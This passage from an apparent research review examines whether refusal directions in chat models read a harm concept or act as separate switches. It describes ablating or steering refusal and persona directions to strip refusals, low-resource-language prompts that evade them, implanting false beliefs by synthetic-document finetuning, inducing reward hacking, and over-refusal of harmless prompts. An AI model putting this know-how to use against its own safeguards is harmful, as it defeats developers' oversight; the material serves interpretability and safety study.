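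It matters which concept the behavior depends on. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the known-entity features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar. Suppressing them strongly raised the "can't answer" features and eventually led Haiku to decline. This suggests that the default to decline depends on whether a name is familiar, which usually goes along with having an answer. A test of whether the "can't answer" features depend on familiarity would find that they do, even though they failed to track whether Haiku knew the particular fact.

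Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and most of the interesting effects required interventions well above the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues think this means they found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes. The substitute model treats attention patterns as given, so the graphs would omit any part of refusal that works by changing where the model attends.

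### How much moral content reaches refusal in OLMo-3

The studies so far show that some features for harm affect refusal. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure how much of a model's moral content affects refusal, and compared refusal with moral judgment under the same kind of swap. The main experiment used OLMo-3 and 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one acceptable and one not. For example, one request might ask for help embezzling money from an employer, and the other for help managing the employer's money honestly.

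A full swap replaces the relevant activity on one request with that on its partner, and changes the activity along both the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment. A restricted swap exchanges only the part that lies in $k$ directions, namely those along which morally loaded and neutral texts differ most. The transfer is the ratio

$$T(k) = \frac{\text{change from the swap restricted to } k \text{ directions}}{\text{change from the full swap}}.$$

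If refusal used the same moral content as judgment, the two transfers should rise together as $k$ grows.

| Number of directions $k$ | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

As the swap covers more moral content, judgment and refusal transfer both rise at first, but refusal levels off at about a quarter while judgment keeps rising. Swapping a single harm direction gives a refusal transfer of 0.33, at least as much as swapping any number of moral directions, and swapping random directions transfers almost nothing. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and makes little use of other moral content. The judgment results are a check on the method because they show that some part of the model uses the content in the swapped directions.

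The formula $T_{\text{refusal}}(k) \approx \min(0.25,\ T_{\text{judgment}}(k))$ fits the refusal column with a typical error of 0.023. It describes a ceiling at 0.25, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because the formula has one adjustable number and three of the four points are nearly equal.

The gap between judgment and refusal is less certain than it looks in the table. Reblitz-Richardson's estimate of the difference in transfer is 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The experiment used 42 pairs, and a calculation made beforehand had predicted that about 140 would be needed. The ceiling has better support. It appeared in the original 23 pairs and again in 19 new ones, and the interval for refusal at $k = 16$ runs from 0.13 to 0.41, which excludes both zero and the judgment value of 0.66. However, that comparison treats 0.66 as exact, and the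 new pairs added no data for judgment.

About 76% of what shifts activity along the refusal direction between paired requests lies outside the 16 moral directions. Even the harm direction leaves two-thirds of the effect unexplained. The remainder could include information about harm that a single direction misses, or it could come from wording or from a detector that only refusal uses. OLMo-3's refusal direction is therefore partly a readout of harm, like A, but causes like those in B and D could account for much of the rest. The experiment also measured activity along directions rather than actual refusals. OLMo-3 refuses few requests whose harm lies in the user's intent (about 17% at the most severe level of one test), so there was little behavior to compare with that activity.

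### The same test in other model families

Results from one model need not carry over to another. Reblitz-Richardson ran similar swaps on Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, two other open chat models, with these results:

| Model | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer from harm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, main experiment | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not given |
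| Llama-3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.12 higher than refusal | 0.38 |

In Llama-3.1, refusal responds to the moral directions as strongly as judgment does, and the harm direction alone recovers clearly less, so refusal in that model depends on more than harm. The fair comparison is with OLMo-3 at the same layer, where the gap between refusal and judgment is 0.10, much smaller than in the main experiment. The choice of layer therefore clearly affects the result, but the two models still differ a good deal in how much moral content reaches refusal (0.85 against 0.43).

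The result for Qwen2.5 is unresolved. Its refusal seems to depend on more than the single harm direction, but with only 19 pairs, the interval for the gap between refusal and judgment runs from −0.04 to 0.25. The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, writes out its reasoning before it answers. During that reasoning, its refusal direction has a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction, against 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. No one has used a swap to test whether this similarity reflects a causal link. Inserting a ready-made argument that the request was harmful into the model's reasoning turned 7 of 7 harmless requests into refusals, and inserting an argument that it was benign turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance. This shows that the model's decisions respond to reasons, but an inserted argument changes the text the model processes as well as the concept, so this is not a strict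 test of causal dependence.

In Llama-3.1, the effect of removing harmful content from the activations also depended on the layer. Removal lowered the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14, but at layer 16 it changed the signal by only −0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adding harmful content at layer 16 raised the signal by 0.142. A second cause could be keeping refusal going after the content is removed, as in network C after H is gone, but it is more likely that refusal is largely determined before layer 16, so removal there comes too late. Testing removal only at layer 16 would have led to the wrong conclusion that refusal does not depend on this content.

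*Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports a negative result that calls for the same caution. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 of its multilingual model changed the probability of refusal words at first, but the effect disappeared before the output. Perhaps refusal doesn't use that direction. But later layers may have corrected the change at layer 10, or the direction may miss most of what the model represents about harm, since it only weakly separates harmful from harmless prompts in this model.

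### Persona, and causes that act after the refusal signal

Even a refusal direction that tracks harm perfectly does not guarantee a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with those under opposite instructions. Adding it at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%, though 56% of the outputs were degenerate text and only 42% complied. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

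The compliant direction is far from the reverse of the refusal direction (their cosine in Llama is −0.18), so the steering does more than cancel the refusal signal. To find out where the steering acts, Zhong and Li tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction at different layers. Refusals stayed at 2.6% when they added it at layer 14 but rose to 42.8% when they added it at layer 22. They infer that the model still computes the refusal signal under the compliant persona, but that the persona keeps it from producing refusals in the late layers.

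Ablating the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but this is weak evidence by itself because the ablation deletes the steering vector at the layer where it was just added. Ablation at layer 18 had almost no effect, as expected, since that layer comes before the steering. The result at layer 22 is more informative. Removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction left them at 1.6%, so the layers after 22 were still responding to persona activity.

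Persona thus affects whether the model refuses, but these experiments do not show that it sets the activity along the refusal direction. They could hardly have shown this, since a vector added at layer 20 cannot affect the earlier layers where the refusal signal forms. Testing whether a model's own persona activity influences that signal would require a swap there.

Under this criterion, the distinction between readout and switch must therefore be a matter of degree and relative to a named concept. OLMo-3's refusal direction gets about a third of its signal from one harm direction, and Llama's depends heavily on broader moral content. Neither result rules out other causes, such as the grammar of a command or a persona that takes effect later. Similarly, when an experimenter adds H, network C passes the test as well as network A does, but C still refuses some harmless prompts because of their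 wording alone.

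## Does the direction follow the concept into cases that training did not cover?

Researchers can test counterfactual generalization without first finding and correctly labeling a harm feature, which an interchange intervention requires. They change the situation and check whether refusal still correlates with harm.

Researchers can apply this criterion in two ways. They can use prompts that separate harm from its signs, such as a harmful request made in plain words. They can also look at cases where the network's own concept changes, as with the poisonous solvent, and check whether refusal changes with it.

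### What each form can separate

A crossed design includes every combination of two factors. Write $R_{11}$ for the refusal rate on harmful prompts with alarming wording, $R_{10}$ for harmful prompts in plain wording, $R_{01}$ for harmless prompts with alarming wording and $R_{00}$ for harmless prompts in plain wording. Then

$$\text{effect of harm} = \tfrac12\big[(R_{11}+R_{10})-(R_{01}+R_{00})\big],$$
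$$\text{effect of wording} = \tfrac12\big[(R_{11}+R_{01})-(R_{10}+R_{00})\big],$$
$$\text{interaction} = (R_{11}-R_{01})-(R_{10}-R_{00}).$$

The interaction compares how much harm matters under alarming wording with how much it matters under plain wording.

| Network | Effect of harm | Effect of wording | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 |

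The interaction is negative in C because harm makes no difference once the wording is alarming. A network that refused only when harm and alarming wording occurred together would have the same two effects as C but an interaction of +1, so the effects alone do not show whether a network refuses when either is present or only when both are. A and D have identical rows, as they will whenever D's private detector is accurate.

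Concept revision does separate A from D, provided that the new knowledge changes H and leaves D's private detector alone.

| Network | A plainly worded request becomes harmful | An alarmingly worded request becomes harmless |
|---|---|---|
| A | starts refusing | stops refusing |
| B | keeps answering | keeps refusing |
| C | starts refusing | keeps refusing |
| D | keeps answering | keeps refusing |

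C rises when H rises but does not fall when H falls, because the alarming words are still there. Teaching networks only about new dangers would therefore make C look like a readout, as does adding harm without also testing its removal.

### Is the refusal direction about grammar?

Harmful prompts in safety datasets are mostly commands, so a direction extracted from them could register the form of the sentence. An independent researcher tested this with 20 sets of four prompts: a harmful command, a neutral command, a harmful statement and a neutral statement. In one set, the commands asked for a tutorial on making a bomb or a candle, and the statements described bombs or candles as things people can make from household materials. The researcher measured activity along a "refusal" direction for all 80 prompts in nine models, from DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B.

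An analysis of variance then divided the variation in these scores among the factors. The size of each effect is its partial eta squared,

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{error}}},$$

where $SS_{\text{effect}}$ is the variation that goes with the factor and $SS_{\text{error}}$ is the variation that no factor explains.

| Factor | Mean partial eta squared | Models with a significant effect |
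|---|---|---|
| Sentence form | 0.638 | 9 of 9 |
| Harmful content | 0.083 | 5 of 9 |
| Interaction | 0.002 | 0 of 9 |

Solving for $SS_{\text{effect}}$ gives 1.76 times the error variation for form and 0.09 times for content. Form therefore accounts for roughly 19 times as much variation as content, a wider gap than the eightfold ratio. The 19-fold figure is approximate because the inputs are averages over nine models. The researcher concluded that the direction registers how typical an instruction looks, and that the "refusal direction" concerns grammar more than danger.

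This conclusion is limited because the experiment used a vector other than the standard refusal direction. The vector came from 15 pairs of short phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", with activations averaged over all tokens. Arditi and colleagues derived the standard direction from whole requests and selected it for its control over refusal. The crossed experiment included no intervention, so we do not know whether its vector controls anything. The vector also ranked harmful prompts almost identically in base models, which hardly ever refuse. That suggests it reflects a general property of text rather than a refusal mechanism.

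This vector does not track harmful requests. A direction that did would respond only to harmful commands and would ignore a statement about bombs, which asks for nothing. Form, content and their interaction would then all have equal effects, but the measured interaction was close to zero.

The researcher tried to address the objection to the first vector by building a second one from the differences between harmful and neutral commands, which share the same sentence form. Form still dominated, at 0.613 against 0.006 for content. But the second vector was the first principal component of those differences, the line along which they vary most. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which may have removed any harm component the differences shared, since that component would be in the average.

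Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) come closer to a fair test in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They built 64 pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share a template. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to" might be followed by picking a front-door lock or drafting a meal plan. They computed the usual difference in mean activations between the harmful and harmless requests in Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, and compared the resulting direction with one from unrelated harmful and harmless datasets. At equal steering strength, the direction from matched pairs changed refusal more. If the refusal direction had mainly reflected sentence form, holding the form constant should have weakened the effect.

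The test prompts came from the same templates as the matched pairs, which may have favored that direction. The words in the slot also differ in how alarming they are, so the experiment is evidence against grammar as the explanation but doesn't rule out vocabulary. Sentence form does have some influence on refusal, as the command feature in Gemma showed. Itai and colleagues also found that directions for two other reasons not to answer, an ambiguous question and a missing fact, affected refusals of harmful requests, and that the direction for harmful requests affected refusals in those two cases. These directions seem to partly represent withholding an answer for any reason.

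### Harmless requests that sound dangerous

Test sets for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, vary the wording more directly. The best known, *XSTest* (2023), has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *XSTest* attributes over-refusal to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model has tied refusal too closely to particular words. The Llama 2 models it tested were ten times the size of the Mistral models and generally more capable, yet they refused more of the safe prompts. Better understanding of the requests evidently did not stop the refusals, as one would expect if wording could trigger refusal independently of that understanding.

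All the prompts in *XSTest*, including the unsafe ones, contain safety-related words, so it covers only half of the crossed design. Networks B and C would both refuse all 450 prompts, while A and D would refuse only the 200 unsafe ones. Telling B from C requires harmful requests without safety-related words. The test set may also become less informative over time. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions that the prompts may be getting easier for the strongest models. Once developers train on similar contrasts, the prompts no longer fall outside what training covered.

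*EVOREFUSE* (2025) generates harder items by adding a context that removes the harm but keeps the alarming words, as in a question about how to kill a person in a battlefield game. C gets this kind of case wrong. But the items are designed so that the model will mistake them for harmful requests, so A might refuse them too, as it might refuse prompts with the harm words that Zhang and colleagues added. A refusal is evidence for a separate route only if the model also says the request is harmless when asked about the same prompt.

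A model's concept of harm may be unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. When *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* withheld the hardest XSTest category from a harm probe's training, the probe scored 0.78 on that category, compared with close to 1 on matched prompts of familiar kinds. The probe may have learned the wrong boundary, or the model may represent harm less clearly in that category. Either way, it would be unfair to expect refusal to follow harm perfectly on these prompts.

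### The same request in another language

Translating a harmful prompt changes its wording but not its harmful meaning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, 2025) translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. Ablating the English refusal direction made models comply with harmful prompts in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, with compliance near or above 90%.

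This is good evidence that the languages share one refusal direction, but ablation would succeed in networks A to D alike. The refusal rates without any intervention say more about what sets the direction. These are the percentages of 572 harmful prompts with which each model complied:

| Model | English | German | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
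| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

The low numbers in German and Japanese rule out a version of network B that detects English spellings, but not one that detects alarming topics. Models partly share features across languages, so the word for "bomb" may activate the same feature in each. Safety training may also have included several of these languages.

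The failures are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute them to how the model represents harmfulness, because harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters outside English, and the harmful prompts that the model answers lie between the two clusters. But their separation score does not track refusal closely. In Llama, the score is higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), though the model refuses far more in German. They also measured separation at the layer where they extracted the refusal direction, so a weak refusal signal could have blurred the clusters.

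Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 25% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik, compared with 5% in English. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1%, 41% and 43%, respectively. Later layers can therefore turn the direction into a refusal much of the time even in Bashkir and Tajik, so much of the problem must be that harmful prompts in these languages do not activate it.

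Directions extracted from Bashkir and Tajik prompts controlled refusal poorly. Ablating the Bashkir direction left compliance in English at 6%, almost unchanged. If the model represents harm in Bashkir, the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts should pick up the harm feature. So either the model barely represents harm in Bashkir, or it does and the feature does not affect refusal. Ivanova found very weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts in these languages, which favors the first explanation. Asking the model in Bashkir whether each request was harmful would be a better test, because a network like A should fail at judging harm and at refusing together.

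### A harmful purpose in a multiple-choice question

A researcher can also keep the wording of a request and change the reason for it. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they began each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, while the base model's accuracy stayed at 100%.

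Haiku still represented which option was correct, since a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The change occurred in the attention heads that select between the options. An attention head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each earlier position, and copies more information from positions where the two match well. When the prompt included a harmful purpose, features for harm on the key side combined with a refusal feature on the query side to lower the match. The heads then often attended as much to the wrong option as to the right one. Suppressing that single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%.

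A score of 48.1% is about what guessing between two options would give. A model that reliably picked the wrong answer for dangerous users would score far lower, so the harmful purpose seems to interfere with the model's choice more than it makes the model lie consistently.

The result supports the idea that refusal tracks harm in unfamiliar cases. When the model has to pick a letter and the question is word for word the same, a feature connected with refusing still responds to the user's stated purpose. Goel and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and leave open whether particular training examples taught the behavior. The stated purposes also contain alarming words, so the feature may be responding to those words instead. One could test this by using the same words in statements of a protective purpose, such as wanting to prevent the harm.

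The interventions on harm gave less clear results than those on refusal. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct answer did not consistently correct the model's choice, but adding it to the incorrect answer raised accuracy to 81%. The researchers suggest that harm may be spread over more features and layers than refusal. The refusal feature also covers more than harm. It interacts in a similar way with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, a case where Haiku typically declines to diagnose and recommends a doctor.

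### Teaching the network something new

None of these tests separates A from D. Concept revision can, but nobody seems to have published the direct experiment of teaching a model that something harmless is dangerous and then measuring its refusals. Several studies cover parts of it.

Models can learn facts that affect their behavior in cases the training did not cover. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The most effective method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook passages and similar texts that presuppose the fact. A model taught this way that cakes bake at 450°F used that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. Most beliefs implanted this way survived argument and instructions to be skeptical. Facts implanted by editing the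 weights directly usually did not carry over to other contexts, and facts that contradict basic science, such as an inverse cube law of gravity, remained fragile under any method.

Generalization is less clear for values. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* used the same method to teach a model that AIs are moral persons. The model's answers to value-laden questions about AIs changed, but its behavior in other contexts changed little. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found that political views trained into a model weaken with distance from the training topic, though they still affected a downstream task. Both results suggest that a revised concept of danger would first affect whether the model refuses closely related requests.

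In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring) without demonstrating it. Reward hacking increased or decreased depending on the documents, so descriptive text can change behavior without giving examples of it. But the documents discussed Claude's own tendency to hack, so a model could have matched the description without inferring anything from a revised concept. *CounterMoral* (2026) also doesn't test whether behavior follows from a revised concept, because it edits moral judgments of actions directly and doesn't change the facts that support them.

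The closest experiment on refusal itself is by Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*. They trained models to refuse hazardous biology questions and, when a special marker was present, to answer the same questions. Keeping the refusal examples fixed, they randomly varied the share of correct answers in the training data from 30% to 100%. They scored each model's selectivity as

$$1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate on harmless questions}}{\text{refusal rate on hazardous questions}}.$$

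Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This is some evidence that refusal uses the model's knowledge. But the correlation is between two measured outcomes, so random assignment does not fully rule out confounding, and the same training covered both knowledge and refusal. A revision test has to add the knowledge after refusal training has ended.

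There is also reason to expect ordinary refusal training to attach to concepts the model already has. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) trained eleven models to associate places with animals, using one arbitrary animal per continent and never stating the rule. A model that learned "crab" for Paris might then produce "crab" for Munich. Across 70 kinds of relation, such labels spread best to untrained members of a category when a linear probe could recover that category before fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. If a probe can also recover harm before refusal training, a "refuse" label learned on some harmful requests should spread to the rest.

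When a model in that experiment gave the wrong animal, the mistake matched what the probe recovered from its activations more often than what the model had said before training. New behavior followed the internal category even when the model could state the correct one. This matters for revision because a model might correctly call the solvent a poison while the category that refusal depends on remains unchanged.

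### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Putting the new fact in the prompt is easier, but the concept may not change. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) gave Qwen3-8B false facts in the prompt and examined its middle layers with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they make more likely. Words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared far more than they did without the fact, so the model could answer as if a claim were true while its activations still marked it as false. After training on documents about thousands of other supplied facts, the model acted on new ones without citing the prompt in 86% of responses to simple questions, up from 9%, and the signs of disbelief largely disappeared. Before any test of refusal, a researcher could use the same lens to check whether the model still marks the supplied fact as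 false.

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite revision, presenting dangerous things as medical treatments. They replaced the real treatment in clinical trial reports with something else, including toxic substances such as mustard gas. Nine models mostly accepted the reports and answered accordingly, with no safety refusals. This doesn't show that refusal follows a revised concept, because the models also answered these questions without the trial reports, so there was no refusal for the reports to remove. The questions also asked what the trials had found, which a model can report without believing that mustard gas is a medicine. Mo and colleagues examined a model's internal processing in one case, where the treatment was a toaster. Ordinary knowledge about toasters was briefly active, then faded as the model processed the context.

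### The missing experiment, and why failing it is ambiguous

A direct test would use two invented additives that the model initially treats as harmless. The researcher trains the model on documents that describe one additive as poisonous and on an equal number that give the other some neutral property. None of the documents mentions refusing, AI systems or misuse. The researcher then gives the model requests that are harmful only because the first additive is poisonous, such as asking how much of it to put in a pitcher for ten guests so that nobody notices the taste.

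The second additive is there because edits have side effects. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) reports that editing unrelated facts, such as facts about the capital of Albania, made a model more willing to justify harm or deception. Let $\Delta R$ be the change in the share of these requests that the model refuses, and $\Delta J$ the change in the share it judges harmful when asked. A useful score is

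$$F = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{poison}} - \Delta R_{\text{control}}}{\Delta J_{\text{poison}} - \Delta J_{\text{control}}}.$$

Suppose that refusals rise from 3% to 43% for the poisonous additive and from 3% to 7% for the control, while judgments of harm rise from 4% to 84% for the additive and stay at 4% for the control. Then $F = (40 - 4)/(80 - 0) = 0.45$, which means that, after subtracting the control's changes, refusals rose a little under half as much as judgments of harm. If judgments for the additive had risen by only 40 points, the same refusals would give $F = 0.9$.

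Network B can also pass the revision test without using H. Documents about a poisonous additive put its name next to words like "fatal", so the name itself may become alarming, and B would then refuse the new requests because of the name. Harmless questions about the additive, such as how to dispose of it safely, would reveal this, because B would refuse them as well. The revision test therefore needs a crossed design. It also needs the reverse case, in which something alarming turns out to be safe, to detect C.

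If refusal does not change, there are at least two explanations besides a separate switch. The model may have learned to repeat the fact without revising its concept of the additive. Or it may apply the revised concept when asked about the additive directly, but not when someone asks for a recipe. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes models that memorize a new fact but cannot use it in a second step of reasoning, and *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) found that even supplying correct facts often helps little with such reasoning. Network A would fail the test in either case, because H would not rise on the request itself.

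There is also no simple way to confirm that the concept has changed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that checking an implanted belief is about as hard as checking any other belief a model might have, and *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have collections of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs. The best available check is to measure several of these tendencies on the same requests used in the refusal test: the model's judgment of the request, its continuation of a story in which someone carries it out, and the activity of the harm feature while the model processes the prompt. If all of them change and refusal does not, a separate switch becomes the most likely explanation.

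## What is shown when the behavior is removed and the concept survives?

The most common finding about refusal directions is that ablating them removes a model's refusals and leaves its knowledge of harm intact. This would happen if refusal were a separate switch, but it would also happen if the direction read the concept of harm, as in network A, because ablating the direction would not remove the concept it reads.

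The table shows what happens to the four example networks on harmful prompts when a researcher ablates the refusal direction or instead removes the shared harm feature H by holding it at 0.

| Network | Refusal ablated: refuses? | Refusal ablated: judges correctly? | H removed: refuses? | H removed: judges correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | Yes | Never | No |
| B | Never | Yes | As before | No |
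| C | Never | Yes | On 475 of 500 | No |
| D | Never | Yes | As before | No |

Ablating refusal has the same outcome in every row, so it gives no reason to prefer one network over another. If $E$ stands for "refusal is gone and judgment is intact", then

$$\frac{P(\text{A}\mid E)}{P(\text{D}\mid E)} = \frac{P(E\mid \text{A})}{P(E\mid \text{D})}\times\frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{D})},$$

and the first factor on the right is 1. Someone who thought A and D equally likely before the experiment should still think so afterwards.

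This kind of result is a single dissociation. It rules out that the refusal direction is itself the network's harm feature, and that the network's judgment of a request depends on whether it is about to refuse, because in either case ablation would damage judgment too. It doesn't settle whether the direction reads the harm concept or works as a separate switch.

Removing H is the informative test because it separates A from B and D. Together with the first experiment, it would give a double dissociation for B and D.

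### Ablating refusal in three chat models

Reblitz-Richardson ablated the refusal direction in OLMo-3 and measured refusal on a set of borderline and harmful requests. The refusal rate fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Accuracy on a 48-scenario test of moral judgment went from 0.75 to 0.73, a difference of one answer.

A starting refusal rate of 0.25 cannot fall far, but the rate depends heavily on the requests. OLMo-3 refused 57.5% of a separate set of clearly harmful requests (62% with a different test set-up), compared with the 17% mentioned earlier for requests with harmful intent. Ablation also reduced the 57.5% rate to zero, so the low rate on the first set does not undermine the finding that refusal can be removed.

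The finding is harder to interpret because OLMo-3 answered many harmful requests even before the intervention. If it classified those requests as harmful, then even the intact model did not always refuse what it classified as harmful. A readout with a high threshold could produce this pattern, for instance if a harm value of 0.5 were enough for the classification "harmful" but refusal began only at 0.8. The experiment cannot settle this, because it tested moral judgment and refusal on different prompts.

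Reblitz-Richardson ran the same comparison on two other models, using the clearly harmful requests:

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Judgment before | Judgment after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.900 | 0.475 | 0.75 | 0.604 |

The changes in judgment for OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 are within the range that random ablations produce. Llama-3.1, however, lost about seven of its 36 correct answers when the refusal direction was ablated, while ablating random directions of the same size left its accuracy at about 0.747 and ablating a persona direction left it at 0.75. Ablating refusal at half strength lowered Llama-3.1's judgment by 8 points, although the model still refused 90% of the harmful requests.

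None of the four example networks would lose judgment in this way, because only refusal uses their refusal direction. The vector ablated in Llama-3.1 must carry something that moral judgment depends on. Reblitz-Richardson connects this with the earlier swaps, in which Llama's refusal responded to broad moral content. A refusal direction estimated in such a model would contain some of that content, so the damage to judgment is modest evidence for a readout. But a difference of means could pick up moral content even if refusal doesn't depend on it, because harmful and harmless requests differ in moral content either way.

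Whether refusal disappears depends on how the direction is removed. The zeros in the table come from editing the model's weights. When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the direction from OLMo-3's activations at a single layer, refusals on 100 harmful requests rose from 62 to 78. The model newly refused 33 requests and newly answered 17, all in coherent text, while five random directions changed no decisions. Judgment again stayed at about 0.75. The direction clearly affects refusal, but some decisions may have moved the wrong way because its activity on a harmless request is not zero.

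### Harm and refusal at two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. Chat templates add a few fixed tokens after each request to mark the end of the user's turn. Without these tokens, models refused harmful requests much less often, which suggested that refusal forms at the template tokens. The researchers therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt.

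At each position, the experiment located one cluster of harmful requests that the model had refused and another of harmless requests that it had answered. It then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, which were the harmful requests it had answered and the harmless ones it had refused.

| Mistake | At the end of the request | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
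| Harmless request, refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

Activations at the end of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the end of the prompt group by what the model is about to do. Zhao and colleagues also tried neighboring positions, but the last token of the request was the only one where activations for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

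At the end of the request, the models tended to represent the harmless requests they refused as less harmful than the harmful ones they answered. If refusal depended only on whether represented harm at that position exceeded a threshold, every refused request would have a higher harm value than every answered one. Something else must therefore have contributed to the decision, possibly wording, as in network C. This comparison is better evidence against a pure readout than any of the ablations.

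Alternatively, the model may have changed its estimate of harm between the two positions. The online summary of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises the objection that activations at the end of the prompt might still group by harm, with the model misjudging the harm of exactly the requests it handles wrongly. The clusters alone cannot rule this out, so the researchers then used steering.

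### The reply-inversion task

Zhao and colleagues took a harm direction from the end of the request and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show that the directions did different things.

They needed a task in which harm and refusal would push the answer in opposite directions. In reply inversion, the prompt describes what a user wants and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognizing harm now calls for an agreeable word, while the word for "harmless" is one that often goes with refusing. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with a cake and a bomb:

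| The user wants to make | No steering | Steering along harm | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| a cake | "No" | "Certainly" (harm added) | "No" |
| a bomb | "Certainly" | "No" (harm subtracted) | "No" |

Steering along the harm direction changed the answer both ways. Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests mostly left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harm direction changes how the model perceives a request, while the refusal direction triggers words of refusal without generally reversing the model's judgment.

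The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. For the cake, "No" is the expected answer if refusal steering leaves the judgment alone, but also if it just makes the word "No" more likely. The bomb example suggests that the word matters, since adding refusal there changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", and a push toward refusal is unlikely to have convinced the model that bombs are harmless. Rewording the question so that "No" means "harmful" would help separate the two explanations. If adding refusal still produced "No", the steering would be promoting the word itself, and the answer would be weak evidence about the judgment.

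A reader of the online summary asked whether the "refusal rate" graphed for this task meant the rate of answering "No". If so, the reader argued, steering had not made the model decline to answer, which is what an actual refusal would be, and this might undermine the claim that the direction mediates refusal. Zhao, the paper's first author, confirmed that the graph showed the rate of "No", because the prompt asked for one of two words. In other experiments, "refusal rate" means how often replies contain stock refusal phrases.

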